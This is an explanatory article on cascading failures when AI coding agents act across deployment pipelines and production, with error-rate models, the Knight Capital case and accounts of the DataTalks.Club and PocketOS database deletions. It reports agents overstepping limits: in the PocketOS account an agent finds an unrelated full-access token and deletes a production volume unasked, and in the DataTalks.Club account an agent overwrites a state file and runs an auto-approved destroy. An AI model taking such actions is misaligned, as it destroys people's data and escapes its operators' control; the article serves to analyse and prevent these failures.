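# Cascading failures when AI agents act across deployment pipelines, staging and production systems

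## From an instruction to a change in a live system

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. It can edit a file, run a terminal command or send a request to a cloud provider. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode all work this way. Software companies first used agents to write code. Many now also let them release the code, alter databases and create or delete servers, so an agent's mistake can reach the system that customers use.

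Human teams have put a long series of stages between a developer's idea and the live system, often because of past failures. An agent may move through these stages faster than anyone can watch, or bypass them. A cascading failure, or cascade, occurs when an early error leads later steps or other systems to do harm that the error could not have done alone.

### The loop and the software around it

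The language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, the list of available tools, instructions about permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved, and a note of the agent's working folder. If the model responds by requesting a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message to the user and no further tool call. A single turn, from the user's request to that final message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

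Every pass sends the earlier messages and outputs back to the model. A wrong conclusion from the fifth call is therefore still part of the input at the fiftieth, and nothing in the loop marks it as doubtful. When the history grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit the detail that would expose the mistake.

The harness also determines which commands need a person's permission. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes settings that range from confirming every action to confirming none. Codex adds a sandbox, which limits a command's access to files and the network. But the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Bolin points out that tools a user plugs in from elsewhere, such as a connector to a cloud provider, have to enforce their own limits.

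### One request, followed to production

Ji and colleagues sort development and operations work into four domains: changes to source files and project settings, building and testing, packaging and release, and the running system. One ordinary request can involve all four domains.

A hypothetical online shop has a database with an orders table that records a price for each order but no currency, because the shop at first sold only in the United States. Last year it also started selling in Germany, and its refund code now works out the currency from the customer's country. A developer types the instruction "add a currency field to orders".

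The agent starts with the repository, the folder that holds the shop's source code and its history. It finds fifty sample orders that the developers keep for testing, all in dollars. It edits the order form and the refund code to use the new field, and writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The migration adds a currency column and fills in "USD" for every existing order. So far the agent has changed only the copy of the code on the developer's laptop, and it has needed only the developer's login. That login usually gives access to everything the developer can open, including saved passwords. A human colleague with the same job might have asked which currencies the shop takes. That question would have been a checkpoint, a point between two steps where a person or a program can stop the sequence, but no software requires anyone to ask it.

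The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code. This requires a token, a secret string that proves to a service that the sender has permission to make a request. (It is unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model processes.) The agent typically uses the developer's token for the code-hosting site, which also lets it read colleagues' comments, upload further edits and, if the site's rules allow, merge the change. The identity-software company Auth0 describes an "attribution gap" when agents borrow human credentials in this way, because the records show a person's name beside the agent's work. A second developer usually reviews the pull request. A reviewer who had worked on the German launch would probably question "USD".

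The pull request starts the pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases the software. The pipeline runs on its own machines with a token that belongs to no particular person. The agent reads the test log. If a test fails, the agent can change either the code or the test, so many teams want a person to review every edit to a test. In the shop's case no test fails, but the agent wrote the new tests from the same fifty orders.

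After the merge, the pipeline installs the new version on staging, a copy of the system for testing before release. It uses a deployment token that should work only on staging. The agent can read the staging logs, place trial orders, restart servers and wipe data, because staging is meant to be safe to break. On a human team, a tester would now try a purchase and a refund. But the team last refreshed staging's data before the German launch, so every trial refund comes out right.

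The migration has already run on staging in under a second. In production, the live system that customers use, it will run against two million real orders. The pipeline connects with a database account that can alter any table, and the agent's script determines what that account does. The agent sees little more than the script's output, a count of changed rows. Traditionally, a database administrator handles this checkpoint by reading the script, taking a backup and picking a quiet hour. Administrators tend to be stricter than code reviewers because a team can restore last week's code in minutes, but last week's copy of the database lacks the orders placed since then.

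Finally, the pipeline uses its production token to put the new code on the production servers. The agent can read error rates and response times and, if its permissions allow, shift traffic between versions or change settings. A release manager would normally give the last approval, or expose the new version to a small share of customers first. All the charts look healthy, but when a customer in Munich returns a pair of shoes that cost 80 euros, the refund code reads the new field and pays back 80 dollars.

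With permissive settings, an agent can open the pull request, wait for the tests, merge the change and watch the release, all from the one instruction. This removes the checkpoints that depended on a colleague choosing to ask questions. The only checkpoints left are those where the software blocks the next step until a person approves it.

### The direct route

The pipeline's stages apply only to changes that go through it. Cloud providers also let customers configure infrastructure through a shared interface called the control plane. A one-line terminal command can send it a request to create a server, resize a database or delete either one. The provider checks that the token is genuine and that its scope (the resources and operations it covers) includes the requested operation, but not whether anyone opened a pull request for the change.

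Suppose the shop's migration had failed on staging because another process had locked the table. While looking for the cause, the agent finds a cloud token in a settings file, where the developer saved it months ago for another job. The agent uses it to send a command straight to the control plane to replace the database that seems stuck. Within the loop, this is one more tool call, in the same form as listing a folder, but it skips review, tests, staging and release approval. The shop loses some sample data if the token covers only staging, but it loses its orders if the token covers the whole account and the agent has the wrong database name.

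The developer's instruction covers only one field in one table, but the token may permit changes to everything the company runs. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case at PocketOS, where an agent with a staging task deleted the company's production database.

### Terraform and its state file

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, a practice known as infrastructure as code. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, reads these files and changes the real infrastructure to match them. An agent can edit the files as easily as any other code and run Terraform from the terminal.

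The three most important Terraform commands are plan, apply and destroy. The plan command compares the files with what exists and prints the differences, ending with a count of resources to add, change and destroy, but it doesn't alter any infrastructure. The apply command produces the same kind of list, waits for a typed "yes", and then makes the changes through the control plane. The destroy command also waits for a "yes", then deletes every resource that Terraform manages in the current workspace. Both apply and destroy have an option that skips the confirmation. Human engineers can catch mistakes by reading the printed plan before they confirm it. If the job was to add one server, forty deletions in the plan are hard to miss. An agent can read the same plan, but it can also type the "yes" itself or use the option to skip it.

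The plan depends on the state file, Terraform's record of which real resources it manages. The file's main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State*, is to link each resource in the configuration to an actual object at the cloud provider. When Terraform creates a server, it records the server's identity in the file. Before any later operation, it updates the file to match the real infrastructure, then uses it to work out what to change. By default, Terraform keeps the state in a local file, terraform.tfstate, although HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage.

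A local state file is easy to leave behind on an old laptop. *What Is Terraform State?*, by the rival vendor Pulumi, explains that without this file Terraform cannot distinguish a resource it should create from one that already exists. The refresh does not fix this, because it looks up only the objects already recorded in the file. A plan made from an empty state file therefore includes building the entire system again, and applying it may well create a second set of servers and networks.

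The opposite mismatch, in which the state file lists a production database that the configuration files omit, is worse because Terraform marks the database for deletion. The destroy command also follows the state file, even if the person or agent running it is wrong about what the file contains. HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* warns that any change in state could lead the next apply to destroy and recreate infrastructure. So an agent that swaps one state file for another deletes nothing at that step, but may cause a later command to delete a live system.

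### Blast radius and cascade

Engineers call everything that a single wrong action can damage its blast radius. The size depends less on the command than on where it runs, since the same few words can delete a test database or the orders database. In their experiments, Ji and colleagues place the same operation either on a contained surface or on a shared or production one, where a mistake spreads to other people and nobody can undo it.

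Blast radius describes the reach of a single action, whereas a cascade is a sequence of failures. The shop's agent made its error when it assumed that fifty sample orders were representative of two million. The error was harmless on the laptop but caused damage once the migration wrote "USD" into real rows and the refund code acted on them. An agent that mistypes a name and deletes the wrong file causes damage in one step, and this becomes a cascade only if something else then fails because the file is missing. The distinction is not always clear, since almost any bad command follows from some earlier misreading.

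These cascades can happen without an agent, and without a broken part at every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an outage at the internet-services company Cloudflare that began when a permissions change caused a database query to return duplicate results. A configuration system correctly processed the duplicates into a valid but oversized file, and the software that handles web traffic correctly enforced its size limit and rejected the file. SiliconANGLE also describes a case at Microsoft's traffic-routing service Azure Front Door, where the control plane generated faulty metadata. An automated check blocked the metadata as intended, but the cleanup that followed triggered a dormant bug in a third component.

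Security specialists often use the word more narrowly, to mean an error spreading from one agent to others. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes lists of software risks that serve as a common vocabulary. In December 2025 it released one for agents, with contributions from more than 100 specialists, according to OWASP (2025). Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, the public draft of the list's entry on Cascading Failures (ASI08), describes a single error that "propagates from one AI agent to another" and leads to system-wide harm. Summaries of the published list have the same emphasis. Tenable, which employs one of the list's leaders, describes an error in one agent spreading through interlinked agents in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), and SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* describes an initial defect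 that spreads across agents and workflows.

A training scenario in Snyk's *Cascading Failures* illustrates the kind of failure OWASP's entry covers. A planning agent receives CPU usage figures in the wrong unit and concludes that busy services are nearly idle. A deployment agent scales them down without checking the figures. A security agent finds no rule against scaling down, and a monitoring agent reports success because the overloaded services have stopped sending alerts. Snyk adds that a failure confined to one agent usually belongs under a different entry. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating a single agent's wrong output as an isolated error that can become a chain of errors only in a system of agents.

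That description fits an agent whose output goes to a person who reads it, but it fits badly once the output goes into a pipeline. The shop had only one agent, yet its error passed through a migration, a database and a refund service, none of which had to be an agent to pass it on. Some of the security literature already accounts for this. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the risks in one family of autonomous agents, describes a chain reaction across planning, memory, execution and feedback loops. Henderson and Nagpal themselves warn that a minor fault can become a "multi-step chain of privileged operations". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the finished list, describes false signals cascading through automated pipelines, with no mention of a second agent.

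For deployment work, the wider sense of "cascading failure" is more useful because it covers a single agent's chain of actions as well as spread between agents. The choice of definition affects which incidents are counted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue that applies OWASP's codes to 451 records of agent failures, assigns ASI08, the code for cascading failures, when a fault spreads beyond its origin "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet". That could include one agent working through several systems. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the "meltdown" of an agent at the coding platform Replit as their example of a rogue agent, ASI10. A reader who searched for cascades only by OWASP's label could miss such cases.

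## Why errors grow along a chain of automated steps

The online shop's agent made one wrong assumption, and every later stage passed it on. A longer chain gives such assumptions more chances to arise. Suppose an agent works through n steps and has the same small chance, e, of making a harmful error at each one. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, so the chance of getting all n right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is then:

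1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Steps | 1% chance of error per step | 0.1% chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

An error rate of 1% per step would be respectable for most human work, but over 50 steps it produces at least one error in about 39% of runs. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that better models alone will not make long workflows dependable. A Codex turn with hundreds of tool calls falls near the bottom of the table, although most wrong tool calls do no harm.

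The right-hand column also shows the value of checking. If a check after every step catches 90% of errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the risk over 50 steps falls from 39% to about 5%. A single check at the end might catch just as many errors, but only after the agent has acted on them.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Teams usually have several checks, such as automated tests, a reviewer and a trial on staging. If three checks each miss 20% of errors, independently of one another, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all three. Suppose instead that every check misses the same tenth of errors, and each still misses 20% of the rest. The share that gets through is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 11%, more than thirteen times as much. Adding more checks of the same kind could not bring it below 10%.

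The figure of a tenth is invented, but the shop's checks had a blind spot of this kind because the fifty sample orders used in the tests and the old data on staging were all in dollars. One reviewer who knew about the German customers would have helped more than any number of extra tests built on the same data.

Voting among several agents has the same difficulty. Patel and colleagues at the agent company Lyzr propose giving each small task to several models and keeping the most common answer. By their formula, five voters that each err 5% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they justify by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings. Different seeds can stop five agents from making the same arithmetic mistake, but they help much less if all five read the same fifty orders, because "USD" is then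 the reasonable answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a verifier adds little when it has only the information the worker had.

### Speed, reach and recovery

The number of harmful actions an agent can take before anyone notices is at most its rate of action multiplied by the time it takes to detect the problem. An agent that runs a command every five seconds can run 240 in the twenty minutes before an engineer looks at a chart, while a person who types one every two minutes would run ten. To limit the agent to ten commands, the team would have to detect its mistakes within 50 seconds.

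A count of actions says little when one command can delete a database. For that case a more useful quantity is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the error × damage within reach × share that nobody can recover

Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance per run of deleting the wrong database, its token reaches order data worth $5 million, and a fifth of that value would be unrecoverable. The expected loss is $10,000 per run. Halving the agent's error rate would cut this to $5,000. Leaving the agent unchanged but limiting its token to staging, where the test data might be worth $20,000 and the same fraction would be unrecoverable, would cut it to $40.

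The three factors can rise together, however. A token that can delete a database may also be able to delete its backups, in which case the unrecoverable share is highest where the reach is greatest. The $10,000 average also obscures the shop's 1% chance of losing $1 million, a loss that a small company might not survive.

### Tight coupling and Knight Capital

The formulas describe a chain of separate steps, but the steps in real systems have hidden connections. These connections are central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in nuclear plants, chemical works and other industrial systems. Perrow looked at two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if each stage follows quickly from the last in a fixed order,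 with little slack to pause or improvise.

Operators of a complex but loosely coupled system have time to work out what went wrong. If the system is tightly coupled but its interactions are simple, they can recognise the fault. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators can face a failure they do not understand and have no time to study. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The Azure Front Door outage, which began with the cleanup after a successful check, fits this pattern.

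Release pipelines have undocumented connections and tight coupling to some degree. The connections come from shared databases, settings and tokens, and the coupling comes from each stage starting automatically when the previous one succeeds. An agent that runs every stage itself tightens the coupling further.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a deployment failure of this kind in 2012, long before AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped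 using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, without retesting the function.

Knight copied the new code to its eight servers over several days starting July 27, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were full, but that information never reached the router. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

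Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the flow of orders. The monitoring tool also fell behind under the volume of trades. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which reactivated Power Peg there too and made the losses worse.

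Both of Perrow's conditions were present at Knight. An old function, a reused flag and a relocated counter interacted in a way that nobody there had foreseen, and the router acted faster than the staff could diagnose the problem. But the SEC's conclusion was much less fatalistic than Perrow's, because it found that a simple written double-check of the deployment could have prevented the event. Patel and colleagues also point to research on "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have very few failures despite their complexity.

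Any one of several simple measures would probably have saved Knight, but its managers did not know beforehand which one they would need. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight tightened the controls on that one system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Even without anticipating the problem with Power Peg, Knight could have set a general limit on how much any system could trade.

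### How one agent's output becomes the next agent's input

Unlike the fixed code in Knight's router, a language model can, at least in principle, notice that an instruction makes no sense, but its position in a chain makes this difficult. An agent receives another agent's output as text in its prompt, and the sentence "all existing orders are in dollars" reads the same whether the sender queried two million rows or guessed from fifty. The receiver often lacks the material the sender worked from. Its task is to act on the message, so checking the claim would take extra tool calls that nobody requested. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, argue that later agents easily accept a malformed tool call or a faulty deduction because every step builds on earlier outputs.

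Wang and colleagues traced this process in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run they recorded where the error entered, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Commonly, a false belief formed in one agent's plan or notes, passed to a second agent in a message, and then became the basis for an action. In ten runs the error began at the first handoff, most often because a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task.

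In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the problem returned in another form.

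These figures come only from failed runs, so they cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes. A language model annotated the runs and no human checked the records, though in 59% of the runs that already had human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the human label. In 92 of the 95 runs, no agent changed a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about damage to live infrastructure, but it is good evidence of how a false belief persists within a group of agents.

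Later agents sometimes recover from earlier errors. To build a training set, Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs and let the agents continue. They needed examples of failure, so they discarded the runs in which later agents recovered. Both datasets therefore omit the runs that would count against the idea that errors accumulate.

### Whether real agents follow the formula

The formula 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that errors are independent and counts each one as final, even if the agent notices and repairs it. The best data on how much these assumptions matter come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures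 task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early results roughly fit a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This is the continuous version of the formula for n steps. The 50% horizon then works like a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. High reliability requires much shorter tasks, since the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate would give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

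Ord took the fit of the constant-hazard model as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from errors. People did much better on long tasks than this model implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. If their risk of failure had been the same in every minute of work, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of the twelve-hour tasks.

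In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/T)^k). A k of 1 gives a constant hazard, while a lower k means that the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent facing a task four times its 50% horizon succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 6%. The constant-hazard formula therefore underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones, because a falling hazard puts more of the risk near the start.

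A hazard rate that falls as a task goes on could mean that agents repair their mistakes. But as Ord noted in 2025, the hazard would also fall if some tasks were harder than others, because the agents that go longest without failing would mostly be those with easy tasks. METR's results suggest this is at least part of the explanation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

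When errors cluster in certain tasks, a long chain can be safer than the formula for independent steps predicts. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk per step, so that the average is still 1%. The chance of an error within 50 steps is then 32%, compared with 39% if every task carried a 1% risk per step. Within 200 steps, it is 49% instead of 87%. But clustering also makes retries and voting less effective. If an agent always fails a certain task, running it again will not help, and neither will a vote among copies of it.

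Correcting errors also lowers the risk, which would fall from 39% to 22% if an agent corrected half of its errors before they did harm. Correction works for a bad edit on a laptop, but less well for a command that deletes production data, because the agent may notice the mistake only after the data is gone. METR's scores don't distinguish between these cases because they measure whether an agent completed a self-contained test task, not what it damaged along the way. Measuring how often agents take wrong actions on systems that resemble live ones requires separate tests.

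The best-supported objection is that agents have become far more reliable on long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but it still warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on reporting by The Information, says that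 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. They doubled every seven months in the data that Ord used in 2025.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's.

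For deployment work, even an 80% success rate is far too low. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes under a constant hazard, but only about two minutes with a k of 0.6. According to Ord, METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k and gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, since measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI systems, difficulty barely changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Cutting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces may therefore make each piece only slightly less likely to fail than the whole job.

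The effect of better agents on total risk also depends on how companies use them. If the error rate per step halves and companies respond by assigning tasks with twice as many steps, the chance of at least one error stays at 39%. If they also run the agents ten times as often, they will have ten times as many failed runs.

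## Three database deletions, step by step

Most failed runs only waste time and computing power, but a few have deleted a production database. In three of these cases, the people involved published enough to reconstruct the chain of events: DataTalks.Club in February 2026, PocketOS in April 2026 and a Replit customer in July 2025. Each involved a single agent, so they count as cascades in the wider sense but not under OWASP's definition. Here, saying that an agent "believed" something means that it wrote messages and ran commands as if that were true.

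### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club teaches data engineering online. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard scores. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, DataTalks.Club founder Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the platform late on February 26 while working on a different website.

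That website, AI Shipping Labs, consisted of static pages on a separate host. Grigorev wanted to move it to Amazon Web Services (AWS) and later replace it with a new version. He planned to copy the static pages first, then move the domain, then try the new version on a subdomain, and switch over only when everything worked. None of these steps required a change to the course platform.

Grigorev already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he added the new website to the same setup. The agent advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month on a second private network. Keeping them apart would have prevented the later failures, because the shared setup let commands meant for a small website reach a live platform with years of data.

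Grigorev had also recently changed computers. He assumed that Terraform kept its state file in shared storage, but the file was on his old machine. At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run the plan command and then apply. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the running platform, so it planned to build everything again, and the agent went ahead as if this were a new environment. The plan listed far too many new resources for a static website, but Grigorev noticed this only after the agent had started creating them. He asked why there were so many, and the agent correctly explained that Terraform had found no existing infrastructure. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

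So far the mistake had done almost no damage. Production was still running, and the new state file on Grigorev's computer should have listed only the duplicates.

He then told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, which sends requests straight to the control plane, and to delete only those. The agent reported that it had found the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer and copied it across. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old records.

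But the agent was still deleting things. Besides using the archive for comparison, it unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent may not have swapped the files deliberately. Local state files have the same default name on every machine, so unpacking one folder over another is enough to replace the state file. A permission prompt before the overwrite would have given Grigorev a chance to object, if he understood what the swap meant.

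The agent then had trouble with the command-line tool and said it would use terraform destroy instead. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler than through AWS CLI". Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The argument would have been sound an hour earlier, when the state file covered only the duplicates, but the old state file was now in place, so the command covered production.

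At about 11 p.m. the agent deleted the database, the private network, the cluster of machines that ran the application, the load balancers and the server that controlled access to the network. Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which suggests that the agent skipped Terraform's confirmation step. Grigorev discovered the damage when he found the course platform down. When he asked where the database was, the agent told him it had deleted it.

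AWS took an automatic snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m., so Grigorev expected to lose less than a day of data. The console showed no snapshots. An event log still listed the latest one, but he couldn't open the snapshot itself. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered both the database and its snapshots. Grigorev had assumed the snapshots would survive. He had never fully tested a restore, and could have caught the mistake weeks earlier by doing so. Deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off, would also have interrupted the deletion.

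Around midnight Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill and promised a response within an hour. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he didn't know about and couldn't see from his own account. After a long phone call, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. While he waited, Grigorev began planning how to rebuild the current course's records, but he expected to lose those of the older courses permanently. The internal team restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion, which recovered the older records too. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

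The formula for independent errors describes this chain badly because one oversight created the conditions for the next. The missing state file caused the duplicates, the duplicates made a cleanup necessary, and the cleanup brought the old state file onto the new machine. As at Knight Capital, an attempted repair made things worse, and in this case it caused most of the damage.

Grigorev blames himself. He writes that delegating Terraform's three main commands to the agent removed the last safety layer. His self-criticism seems fair, since the agent's advice at the start was better than his decision. But the agent also made two serious errors. It replaced a file that determined what later commands would delete, then ran the broadest of those commands without checking what the file contained. Grigorev no longer lets the agent run commands or write files in Terraform work, and he reads every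 plan himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform does not manage, with a daily restore test.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS supplies software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published the first account on X, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane blames both Cursor, the code editor whose agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

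The deletion took place on Friday, April 24. Crane posted on Saturday, April 25, that it had happened "yesterday afternoon". Elsewhere in the post he refers to a Friday afternoon and describes April 23 as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. Leib (2026), in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which wrongly implies that the deletion happened on Saturday.

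The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. It then tried to delete a volume, the storage disk attached to a service, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane's post doesn't explain how this would have fixed the credentials. The natural step was to report the mismatch and ask what to do.

The agent needed a token to delete the volume. It searched the developer's files and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and believed it could do little else, but it gave access to everything in the account. A token limited to staging, or no token on the machine, would have stopped the agent at this step.

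The agent then sent Railway a single request, volumeDelete, with the volume's ID. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway's control plane accepted the valid token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The same deletion through Railway's website would have taken effect only after 48 hours. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had a realistic chance to stop it.

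The deletion also disrupted the rental companies that used PocketOS. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. The newest rental companies were missing from that copy, though the payment service Stripe continued to bill them.

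Three days after Crane's post, Railway responded with its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the command and the lack of confirmation but differ on three other points.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that "every token is effectively root", meaning each had unlimited access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind, but he admitted that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about what Railway offered, but Abdelwahab's admission supports Crane's complaint that nothing warned him.

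Crane quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he concluded that everything from the last three months was gone. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. The old interface the agent used had marked the customer's backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable. Abdelwahab doesn't dispute the sentence Crane quoted. A customer who read the documentation and saw the backups marked as deleted would have reached the same conclusion.

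Their accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they wrote at different times. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates his message to Monday, April 27, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved.

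Why this took about two days to arrange is less clear. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone was already working on the ticket (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026). Crane's post is inconsistent about Cooper's response. In it, Crane quotes a reply Cooper sent soon after the deletion, then complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Whatever the explanation, much of the disruption to the rental companies came from a failed handoff between people, after the agent had finished.

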